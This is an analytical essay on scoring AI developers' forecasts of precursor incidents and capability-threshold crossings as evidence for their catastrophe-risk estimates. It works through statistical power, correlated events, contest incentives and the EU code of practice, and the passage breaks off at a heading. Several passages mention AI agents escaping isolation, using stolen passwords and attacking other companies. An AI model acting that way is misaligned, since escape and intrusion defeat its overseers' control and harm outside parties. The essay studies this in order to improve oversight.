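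By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each participant's accuracy on those questions with their forecasts of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than inaccurate ones.

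Both groups badly underestimated how well AI would do on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to the actual results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
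| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are only weak evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Each result alone favours the experts by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, but all four depended heavily on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk could also rest on beliefs that a mathematics medal doesn't test, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone.

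On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A regulator deciding which group to trust based on past accuracy would have chosen the experts if it looked at the AI questions and the superforecasters if it looked at the climate questions.

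Forecasters' accuracy can vary even within AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which machine learning researchers became better calibrated about benchmarks by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. A later group of forecasters did better on 2025's benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts were about right for two tests and fairly close for two more, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, which tests hacking skills and is the most relevant of the five to the recent break-ins. If skill doesn't carry over reliably from one benchmark to another, there is little reason to assume it carries over to catastrophes.

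### What the tournament's null result can show

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so participants' skill didn't vary much, at least between groups. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which makes them a poor guide to who understands the world best. Individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule of predicting no change.

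Noise of this kind makes real relationships hard to detect. Suppose the true correlation between skill and catastrophe forecasts is 0.5, but only a tenth of the variation in participants' scores reflects lasting skill. The expected correlation between scores and catastrophe forecasts is then 0.5 × √0.1, or about 0.16. With 169 participants, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament could easily have missed a strong relationship.

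The correlations also show only whether forecasters who were accurate on common events gave higher or lower risk estimates. They can't show whether those estimates were closer to the truth, which is the regulator's question, because nobody knows the true risk. If inaccurate forecasters were equally likely to overestimate and underestimate the risk, the correlation would be zero even if skill carried over perfectly. The accurate forecasters would then agree with one another more closely, but they could also agree because they had read the same arguments.

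Many of the questions were also poorly suited to showing which group is right about catastrophic risk, because their outcomes can't favor either group when both made the same forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that experts and superforecasters often gave the same short-run forecasts while disagreeing strongly about the catastrophe the questions were meant to predict.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than humans would make the same pattern of forecasts in good faith.

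In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a much larger gap than the one between the groups. So a regulator might gain more by combining several developers' precursor forecasts than by working out which developer forecasts best.

### Whether a poor record can discredit a forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, a reliable theory or personal judgement. In their view, AI extinction has no similar events and no such theory, so only judgement is left, and a forecaster's track record on other questions can't justify trusting that judgement. For example, an excellent record of predicting elections would not be a reason to believe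 a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

This comparison understates the value of precursor scoring. An agent's escape from its developer's control may have some of the same causes as a catastrophe, whereas elections have nothing to do with aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future success at forecasting milestones, but they don't think it is evidence of success at forecasting extinction.

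They also argue that scores can't detect a forecaster who greatly overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who reports the true probability of every event, and another who does the same but never reports less than 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for a 95% chance that the first gets the better log score. With the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion.

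Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each separately. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and the number of questions needed falls to around 100,000 with either rule. If every question concerns an event that rare, roughly a thousand would be enough with the log score. Overestimation is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, although a developer would still need centuries to answer a thousand such questions about its own serious incidents.

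They focus on overestimates because people use high estimates to justify restricting AI. But a developer's "very low" rating isn't based on similar events or a reliable theory either, so the argument applies equally to a company that uses a low estimate to justify a launch.

A defender of precursor scoring could accept much of this and still argue that a poor record can be a reason to distrust a forecaster, even if a good record isn't enough to justify trust. A developer that is repeatedly surprised by its own models probably doesn't understand them well enough to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

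Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's catastrophe forecast is sound. It believes that 95% of developers with sound forecasts would have good precursor records, and that 70% of developers with unsound ones would too. A good record then raises the probability that the forecast is sound to only 58%, while a poor record lowers it to 14%. A poor record can therefore shift the regulator's confidence much more than a good one. But if a poor record would lower its confidence, a good one must raise it at least slightly, because the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each record is, must average 50%.

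The asymmetry also depends on the assumption that developers with sound catastrophe forecasts rarely have poor records. If only 75% of them had good records, a poor record would lower the probability that a developer's catastrophe forecasts are sound only to 45%. Allen and colleagues describe a forecast that is exactly right about every extreme value and badly wrong about ordinary ones, so a poor record on common events doesn't logically rule out accuracy about rare ones. For example, the superforecasters who gave an Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance may still be right about extinction.

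How much a poor record should count therefore depends on what the developer got wrong. Suppose it gave a 2% chance that its agents would attack an outside system in the next year, and they did so three times. It has misjudged how its models behave and how well it can contain them, and a low catastrophe forecast probably depends on both judgments. Missing its own release dates would be much weaker evidence against that forecast. If it scored poorly because it expected too many incidents, that would not be a reason to think it was playing down the risk of catastrophe. Besides the score, the regulator needs to look at what the developer got wrong and whether its forecasts were too high or too low.

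Even when a poor record discredits a developer's forecast, it doesn't provide a better one. If the developer had put the risk of catastrophe at 0.01%, the three attacks would be a good reason to distrust that figure, but they wouldn't show whether the true risk was 0.1% or 5%. The regulator would still have to decide what level of risk to assume.

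## How much a few developers and a few events can reveal

A poor precursor record should count against a developer only if the regulator can tell it apart from bad luck. That is often impossible with a handful of leading developers and only a few serious events a year.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an error of a given size. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the test rejects a true claim. Suppose a bakery says that 1% of its loaves are burnt, but the true figure is 5%. A customer who buys 20 loaves has a 36% chance of finding no burnt ones, so a sample of 20 has little power to detect the error.

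### Twenty developer-years

Five developers over four years also provide 20 observations, one per developer-year. Suppose each developer claims a 1% yearly chance of a severe precursor, such as an agent disabling a hospital's network, but the true chance is 5%. For now, assume the developer-years are independent.

If the 1% claim is true, the chance of no events is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%. The chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5%. That leaves 1.7% for two or more. A regulator that rejected the claim after a single event would raise a false alarm 18% of the time, while one that waited for two events would do so about 2% of the time.

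If the true chance is 5%, the same formulas give 35.8% for no events, 37.7% for one, and 26.4% for two or more. The regulator would therefore miss a fivefold understatement almost three times out of four.

To detect a true chance of 5% 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the regulator would need about 110 developer-years, which would take 22 years with five developers. It would reject the claim if there were four or more events, which would happen 2.5% of the time if the claim were true and 80.6% of the time if the true chance were 5%.

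Twenty developer-years without an event also reveal little. They favour the 1% figure over the 5% figure by a factor of only 2.3, and a single event in the same 20 developer-years would favour the 5% figure by the same factor. By a common shortcut, the rule of three, the highest plausible rate after n trials without an event is about 3/n, or 15% for 20 developer-years.

Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model that gives no harmful response to 520 independent prompts probably has a harm rate below 0.57% on prompts of that kind. By Kaur's figures, 299 clean trials are enough to make a 1% harm rate implausible. Testers can easily run 299 prompts, but five developers would need 60 years without a severe precursor to provide as much evidence.

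*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) shows that, in tests comparing two failure rates, the chance of missing a real difference falls towards zero as the observation period grows. But the period may have to be very long. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of nuclear power. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) uses the nuclear industry's accident record to reject the industry's predicted accident rates with very high confidence, but that record covers at least 500 times as much experience as 20 developer-years.

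### Frequent events give more power

A regulator can learn much faster from common incidents. Suppose one developer forecasts 10 incidents a year and the true rate is 20. Under the Poisson model of independent incidents, the probability of k incidents is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!, where μ is the expected number. The chance of 16 or more incidents is 4.9% if μ = 10 and 84% if μ = 20. A regulator that rejects the forecast at 16 incidents will therefore usually catch the error within a year, using data from only one developer.

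An 80% chance of detecting that the true rate is twice the claimed rate requires a period long enough to expect about nine events at the claimed rate. The table shows how long that takes if five developers all claim the same rate and all understate it by a factor of two.

| Claimed rate per developer | Developer-years needed | Time with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a year | 0.9 | 2 months |
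| 1 a year | 9 | Under 2 years |
| 1 in 10 years | 90 | 18 years |
| 1 in 100 years | 900 | 180 years |

The events near the top of the table are usually the furthest from catastrophe. Among nuclear accidents, for example, more severe ones are rarer. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) estimates a 67% chance of at least one accident rated 4 or higher on the seven-level international scale in any five years, and a 14% chance of at least one at level 7. Under the Poisson model, a regulator would therefore wait about seven times as long to see a given number of level 7 accidents as to see the same number rated 4 or higher.

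A regulator could therefore learn within months whether developers understand their routine incidents, but might never learn whether they understand the severe ones. Even for routine incidents, this assumes that every incident is recorded.

### When events move together

AI developers use similar methods and face many of the same attackers, so a new attack technique could cause incidents at several of them in the same year. In the extreme case, a severe precursor happens at all five developers or at none, and the 20 developer-years provide only four independent observations. The regulator's false-alarm rate then rises from 1.7% to 3.9%, and its chance of detecting a true rate of 5% falls from 26% to 19%. At that true rate, the chance of four years without a severe precursor is 81%, compared with 36% if the developers were independent.

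Partial dependence is more realistic. Statisticians estimate its effect by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here n is the number of observations, m is the number in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the five developers' outcomes in the same year have a correlation of 0.25, the 20 developer-years provide as much information as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 10 independent observations. Kaur recommends reporting this figure for safety tests whose prompts come from shared templates, but warns that it is an approximation and should not be used as the sample size in exact formulas.

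The same problem limits what a regulator gains by asking each developer more questions. The Hugging Face break-in could have resolved separate questions about whether OpenAI's agents would escape their isolation, use stolen passwords, attack another company and force OpenAI to block a test. If a regulator asks a developer 20 questions a year and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the questions provide about as much information as seven independent ones. Asking 100 would raise that only to about nine, and no number of questions could raise it above 10.

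Questions that overlap in this way are easy to generate. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used rounds of 1,000 questions to compare AI forecasting systems. Half of the questions were combinations of others in the same round, and many were about the same quantity on eight different dates. A regulator could likewise ask about incidents by month, severity and type of victim, but one week of serious incidents could determine dozens of the answers.

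A hidden common cause can also make the best forecaster score worse than a rival. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of events that all have a 25% chance or all have a 75% chance, with either case equally likely. The correct forecast for each event is 50%. But if one rival says 25% throughout and another says 75%, the probability that one of them beats the correct forecaster approaches 100% as more events are added.

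Clustering within one developer weakens the test of incident counts too. Suppose the developer that forecast 10 incidents a year is right, but incidents come in bursts of four. The chance of seeing 16 or more in a year rises from 5% to 24%, so the regulator would often reject a correct forecast. To bring false alarms back below 5%, the regulator would have to raise its threshold to 24 incidents, and its chance of detecting a true rate of 20 would fall from 84% to 38%. Counting each burst as one event corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't restore the lost power, because the forecast then implies only 2.5 events a year.

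The Poisson model can be extended to allow for extra variation. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists this extension, called the Poisson–Gamma or negative binomial model, among the most common choices for hazardous events on roads. Using it for AI incidents would require estimating how strongly the incidents cluster, which is hard with only a few years of data.

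Models and safeguards also change within the year. Suppose a developer forecasts 10 incidents for the year. Its model causes them at a rate of 20 a year until the end of June, when a safer model cuts the rate to 5. The expected total is 12.5, so the regulator has only a 19% chance of seeing the 16 incidents it needs to reject the forecast. It could instead test the first six months separately, when the forecast implies five incidents, and reject at 10 or more. That would catch the error 54% of the time, but the result would apply to a model the developer no longer used.

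### Pooling developers

The 20 developer-years come from combining developers' records, but pooling works well only when the developers are wrong in the same way. Suppose four of them have a 1% yearly chance of a severe precursor and the fifth has a 5% chance. The pooled test then rejects the shared 1% claim only about 5% of the time, so it would nearly always miss the one developer whose claim is wrong.

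Testing the fifth developer separately is better but still weak. If the regulator rejects that developer's claim after any event in four years, it has a 19% chance of catching the error and a 4% chance of a false alarm. But if the regulator did this for all five developers and all their claims were correct, it would have an 18% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one.

Adding more developers may help less than the increase in observations suggests. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated tests of whether a variable is related to a rare event. When the number of events stayed the same, adding observations without events did not increase the tests' power. Including a dozen small developers that rarely have incidents would similarly reveal little about why incidents happen at the large ones.

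A compromise is to estimate each developer's rate from its own record and then move that estimate towards the industry average, with larger adjustments for developers that have less data. This reduces the effect of luck but also makes an unusually dangerous developer look more ordinary. With only five developers, the regulator would have little evidence of how much their true rates differ, which it needs to know to decide how large the adjustments should be.

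### Updating from a prior

A regulator can begin with a range of plausible rates, called a prior, and revise it as evidence arrives, rather than simply accepting or rejecting a claim. For event counts, a convenient prior for the yearly rate λ is a Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ). Its mean is *a*/*b*, and the regulator can think of it as equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *b* developer-years.

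If k events happen in t developer-years, the Poisson probability of that result is proportional to λᵏe^(−tλ). Multiplying this by the regulator's initial Gamma distribution gives a result proportional to λᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹e^(−(b+t)λ), which is another Gamma distribution. The regulator therefore adds k to a and t to b, and its new estimate is (a + k)/(b + t).

Suppose the regulator starts with a = 1 and b = 50, so that its first estimate is 2% a year. The table shows what its estimate should be after 20 developer-years.

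| Severe precursors seen | Estimated yearly rate | Chance that the rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 2.0% | 8% |
| None | 1.4% | 3% |
| One | 2.9% | 14% |
| Two | 4.3% | 32% |

This is more useful than a failed test, because even one event changes the estimate and the regulator can act on a 14% chance that the rate is above 5%. But the result depends heavily on the prior. A developer that was very confident in its safeguards might start with a = 10 and b = 1,000, which gives an estimate of about 1%. After two events, its estimate would rise only to 12/1,020, or about 1.2%.

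Twenty developer-years of data cannot show which prior was better, so the regulator has to ask where the developer's confidence came from. Nuclear analysts have faced the same difficulty. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats severe accidents as lesser incidents that happened to escalate, so that the lesser incidents, which are more frequent, can inform the estimate, but it takes its priors from engineering judgment. Such judgment can be badly wrong. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that the nuclear industry's safety analyses greatly underestimate accident risk. A regulator should therefore be reluctant to accept a strong prior from the company whose forecast it is checking.

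### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Developers mostly forecast their own incidents, which makes their scores hard to compare. A developer that correctly gives a 5% chance to each of its questions has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, while one that correctly gives 50% has an expected score of 0.25. The first would look far better, even though both developers' probabilities are correct. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against comparing Brier scores across questions with such different base rates.

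Comparisons are fairer when forecasters answer the same questions. MacKay shows that when two forecasters typically differ by 10 percentage points, a gap of 0.02 between their average Brier scores over 100 independent questions is good evidence that one is better. Smaller samples are much less reliable. When true probabilities are near 50%, a forecaster who is always 10 points off still beats a perfect one 2% of the time over 400 questions and 16% of the time over 100. By the same calculation, the worse forecaster wins about a third of the time over 20.

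Guaranteeing a good choice among several forecasters takes many more questions. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves that 2 ln(n/δ)/ε² independent questions are enough to choose, from n honest forecasters, one whose expected score is within ε of the best, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For five forecasters, an ε of 0.01 and a 95% chance of success, that is about 92,000 questions. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a few hundred questions would often be enough, but even that many independent questions about serious incidents would take decades to resolve.

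The most informative comparison may be between a developer and outsiders who forecast that developer's incidents. The developer has inside information, so its forecasts should be clearly more accurate. If the outsiders did better over a long series of questions, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the developer's skill or candour.

### Why a league table rewards bold bets

Publishing a ranking of a few developers distorts their forecasts in the same way as a prize for first place. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting more than 90%, it can win whenever the event happens,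 which raises its estimated chance of winning to 80%.

For rare precursors, the same incentive pushes forecasts towards zero. Suppose five developers all believe there is a 10% chance of a serious attack on the industry this year. Whoever reports the lowest probability has a 90% chance of ranking first. A ranking would therefore encourage developers to understate the probability of the events that the regulator most needs to hear about.

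Asking more questions may not help if their outcomes share a cause. A developer could answer every question as though the next generation of agents were certain to be easy to contain, and it would score very well if they were. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, since someone who gambles this way is unlikely to be lucky in all of them, but for AI developers each extra period could mean waiting another year.

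Even when nobody gambles deliberately, the winner of a large contest may be mostly lucky. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers and got nearly identical scores, while a few of the many weaker ones happened to err toward the actual outcomes. A contest among five developers would produce fewer lucky outliers, but it would also have far fewer than 100 independent questions.

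Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that a clear leader can gain from caution rather than exaggeration, as MacKay did, even when all forecasts are due in advance. In one case, an expert knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while rivals always say 50%. With 32 or more events, the expert is more likely to win by reporting 30% and 70% instead. They also find that two forecasters stay roughly honest if both think they could win and each is unsure enough about what the other will report. A regulator couldn't count on that uncertainty among developers that know each other's products well.

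Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which rises or falls by 1/n times the gap between its score and the others' average. If one of five developers has a Brier score of 0.1 and the others have 0.2, its chance is 22% instead of 20%. The lottery makes honesty the best strategy, but accuracy has little effect on who wins.

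A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the best forecaster almost always gets the prize. Over 100 events, though, the best forecaster in this example would win 22 lotteries on average and each of the others 19.5, so another developer would often win the prize by luck.

A regulator can publish each developer's score without naming a winner, along with a range showing how much luck could have changed it and the score of outside forecasters who answered the same questions. The developer can't change the outsiders' score, so as long as it cares about the size of the gap between the two scores and not about its rank, its best strategy is still to report what it believes.

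## Capability thresholds tested by the developer that forecasts them

The European Union already asks AI developers for one kind of precursor forecast. Its voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks each signatory to estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. But the signatory also defines those levels, chooses the tests and decides whether a model has reached a level. Threshold crossings are therefore a hard test of the first premise, that precursors resolve often and clearly.

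### The estimates that the European code requires

Under Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each signatory writes a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers. For every risk with tiers, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, justify the estimate, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts that several companies produce together.

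Once an end date is fixed, a regulator can score a probability distribution but not a range alone. A company that expects to cross a threshold in "six to eighteen months" hasn't said how unlikely it considers a crossing in month twenty. The regulator would fix this by asking for the probability that the crossing falls within the range.

The code also requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months once a model is on the market. Each update needs a date, a version number and a log of what changed and why. The signatory must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of confirming the update. The AI Office should therefore be collecting dated estimates from named companies, together with the definitions they used. It would need to score every version of an estimate, because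 the code treats information about future developments as subject to change, and a company could otherwise correct a bad forecast a week before a model crosses the threshold.

There will be few crossings to score. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the code, has three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A company that started in the lowest tier for all three could make only six crossings. The framework has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, so the duty to forecast doesn't seem to cover that risk.

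OpenAI may have no cyber offence threshold left to forecast unless it adds a fourth tier. Its third tier has almost the same definition as the Critical level in its *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI's public summary gives no estimate of when its models will reach any tier. The version that the AI Office receives may include estimates, but outsiders can't score them because they can't see that version.

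### What anonymity does to a score

In March 2026, a taskforce of the code's signatories and the AI Office discussed a more regular system in which companies would answer forecasting questions twice a year and the answers would be pooled and anonymised. No public decision seems to have followed. CADE's summary of the taskforce's 17 July meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), covers the monitoring of models after release, competition from less careful developers, and copyright, but does not mention forecasts.

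Pooling would let the AI Office check the industry's forecasts as a whole but not any one company's. Suppose five developers give probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% that they will cross their next cyber tier this year. Together they expect 1.5 crossings, so if two happen, the pooled forecast looks about right, whichever developers crossed. But the five developers' average Brier score would be 0.15 if the ones that said 40% and 50% crossed, and 0.39 if the ones that said 10% and 20% did.

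A company that forecasts anonymously has less reason to lower its estimate to reassure investors or avoid a delay. Combined forecasts also tend to be more accurate than individual ones, so the pool could help the AI Office plan, but it wouldn't show which developer's catastrophe forecast deserves more trust.

Permanent pseudonyms wouldn't hide the companies' identities for long, because companies announce some crossings. Anyone who saw that one pseudonym's cyber question resolved yes in September could guess that it belonged to OpenAI. It would be better for the AI Office to keep the names, score each company and tell it the result in private. The office already receives named estimates under Measure 1.1, so it could start with those. But if companies copied the pooled figure into their own frameworks, as the code seems to allow, their scores would measure the industry's judgement instead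 of their own.

### How the developer's choices settle the outcome

Suppose that in January a developer gives a 30% chance that one of its models will, by 31 December, be able to give novices serious help in making a known biological weapon. It plans to test for this with 100 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, and to declare the threshold crossed if a model answers at least 80 correctly. In December its new model gets 72 right, gets 18 wrong and refuses to answer 10. The developer reports that the threshold was not crossed, so its Brier score is 0.09. Changing any one of the decisions in the table would have put the model over the threshold and made the score 0.49.

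| Decision | What the developer did | What would have produced a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Which test to run | Troubleshooting questions: 72 | A test of textbook biology: 91 |
| How hard to draw out the model's ability | One attempt at each question: 72 | Best of five attempts, with a search tool: 84 |
| How to count refusals | As failures: 72 | As successes: 82 |
| When to test | On 5 December: 72 | On 28 December, after further training: 81 |
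| Where to put the cut-off | 80 | 70 |
| What to do about doubt | Declare only a positive finding | Declare if experts can't rule a crossing out |

Developers make all of these choices, and none is obviously dishonest. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the European rules leave companies considerable discretion in choosing tests, and that differences in their methods and baselines make the results hard to compare. OpenAI, for example, judges help for novices against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also writes that it can't yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so someone writing a precise forecasting question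 about that policy can't take the test from its text.

Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer, and having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, because people may later find ways to draw out more.

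Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so anyone testing a model's dangerous capabilities has to decide how to score refusals. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested Astra's capabilities. That choice risks overstating the model's ability in order to avoid missing a real danger. Lena considers it defensible but objects that OpenAI's report presents it as a technical detail, with no sign that it reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse.

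In the same October 2024 entry, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. The delay gave staff time to improve elicitation, and Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. Both decisions may have improved the tests, but a forecast question with a deadline during those three days would have closed without a result.

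Anthropic's test of automated research shows how much the interpretation of a score depends on the cut-off. The company tests whether models can find the causes of research problems that its staff have already solved, and believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2, an unreleased model, scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz. But the test leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could already diagnose reliably. If those had made up 60% of the original set and Model 2 could solve all of them, it would have scored 85% on the full set. The full set would presumably need a higher cut-off, which Anthropic would also have to choose.

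### When a test stops giving answers

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report.

Saturation is a problem for forecasting because many capability tests can show that a model hasn't reached a threshold but not that it has. OpenAI says some of its evaluations can help rule out a crossing, but a model can pass them without having reached the threshold. If a model fails such a test, the resolver can clearly answer no. Once models start to pass, the resolver must rely on what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The questions therefore get harder to resolve as models approach the threshold, which is when a regulator most needs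 the answers.

A developer can build a harder test, but its old forecasts will then be about a test it no longer uses to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Someone who correctly predicted in January that a model would pass every existing research test by August would still have been wrong to expect the developer to declare the threshold crossed.

### Thresholds that move after the forecast

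Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Several revisions changed the thresholds.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It added that confidently ruling out that level was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy containing the thresholds.

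The version in force since July has a single threshold for automated research, set much higher than the ability to do entry-level work. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Suppose that in January an outsider had given an 80% chance that Anthropic would declare by the end of the year that a model had crossed AI R&D-4. If Anthropic never ruled on that retired level again, a strict resolver would have to answer no, even if a model became able to do all of an entry-level researcher's work in April. A more lenient resolver might void the question. Either way, the outsider would get no credit for a forecast that may have been right about the technology.

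Anthropic had reasons for rewriting its policy that were unrelated to forecasts. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy paired each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic now argues that one company can't keep the overall risk low if its competitors don't take similar measures. It has also acknowledged that lower or more easily measured thresholds for automated research might be sensible.

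Clarifying a threshold's wording can change whether it has been crossed. The February version described a dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but they still had to wait for computing time, progress might speed up by only 40%. The threshold would then be crossed under those readers' interpretation but not under Anthropic's.

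In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to track the danger more closely. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes the main danger reasonably well but worries that it is too narrow, because it covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts. He also expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. If a model seemed dangerous without technically crossing one, he expects they would still act. That may be sensible risk management, but it makes a forecast about the written threshold partly a forecast about whether the company will still agree with that threshold.

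The current definition of dramatic acceleration leaves especially wide room for judgement. It requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would have expected without much help from AI, and to find it plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase. How one of Anthropic's forecasts resolves could therefore depend on another of its forecasts. Mythos Preview put Anthropic's models several months ahead of their previous trend, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump.

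Other developers besides Anthropic have this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' policies against practices from other high-risk industries, found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. It also found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. The European code requires a log of changes, which should at least show when a definition has changed.

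### METR's review of a threshold not crossed

In its May 2026 review, METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research. However, it found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate.

The weakest evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected to its small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and had found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no, which matters in a small survey. Even if ten randomly chosen people all answer no, up to about a quarter of all staff could still plausibly think yes.

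METR also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It wrote that, given only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

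A forecast question about this case could have resolved either way, depending on its wording. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not justify the claim, but the claim was true. The question's writer would have had to choose in advance whether to ask if the claim was justified or if it was true, and its truth is what matters for risk.

The review also supports a resolution date some months after the event, since the delay produced better evidence. A delay would help less with models that a company keeps for itself, such as Model 2, because outsiders can't learn much from an absence of public reports about a model the public has never used.

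### How caution can make an honest forecast look wrong

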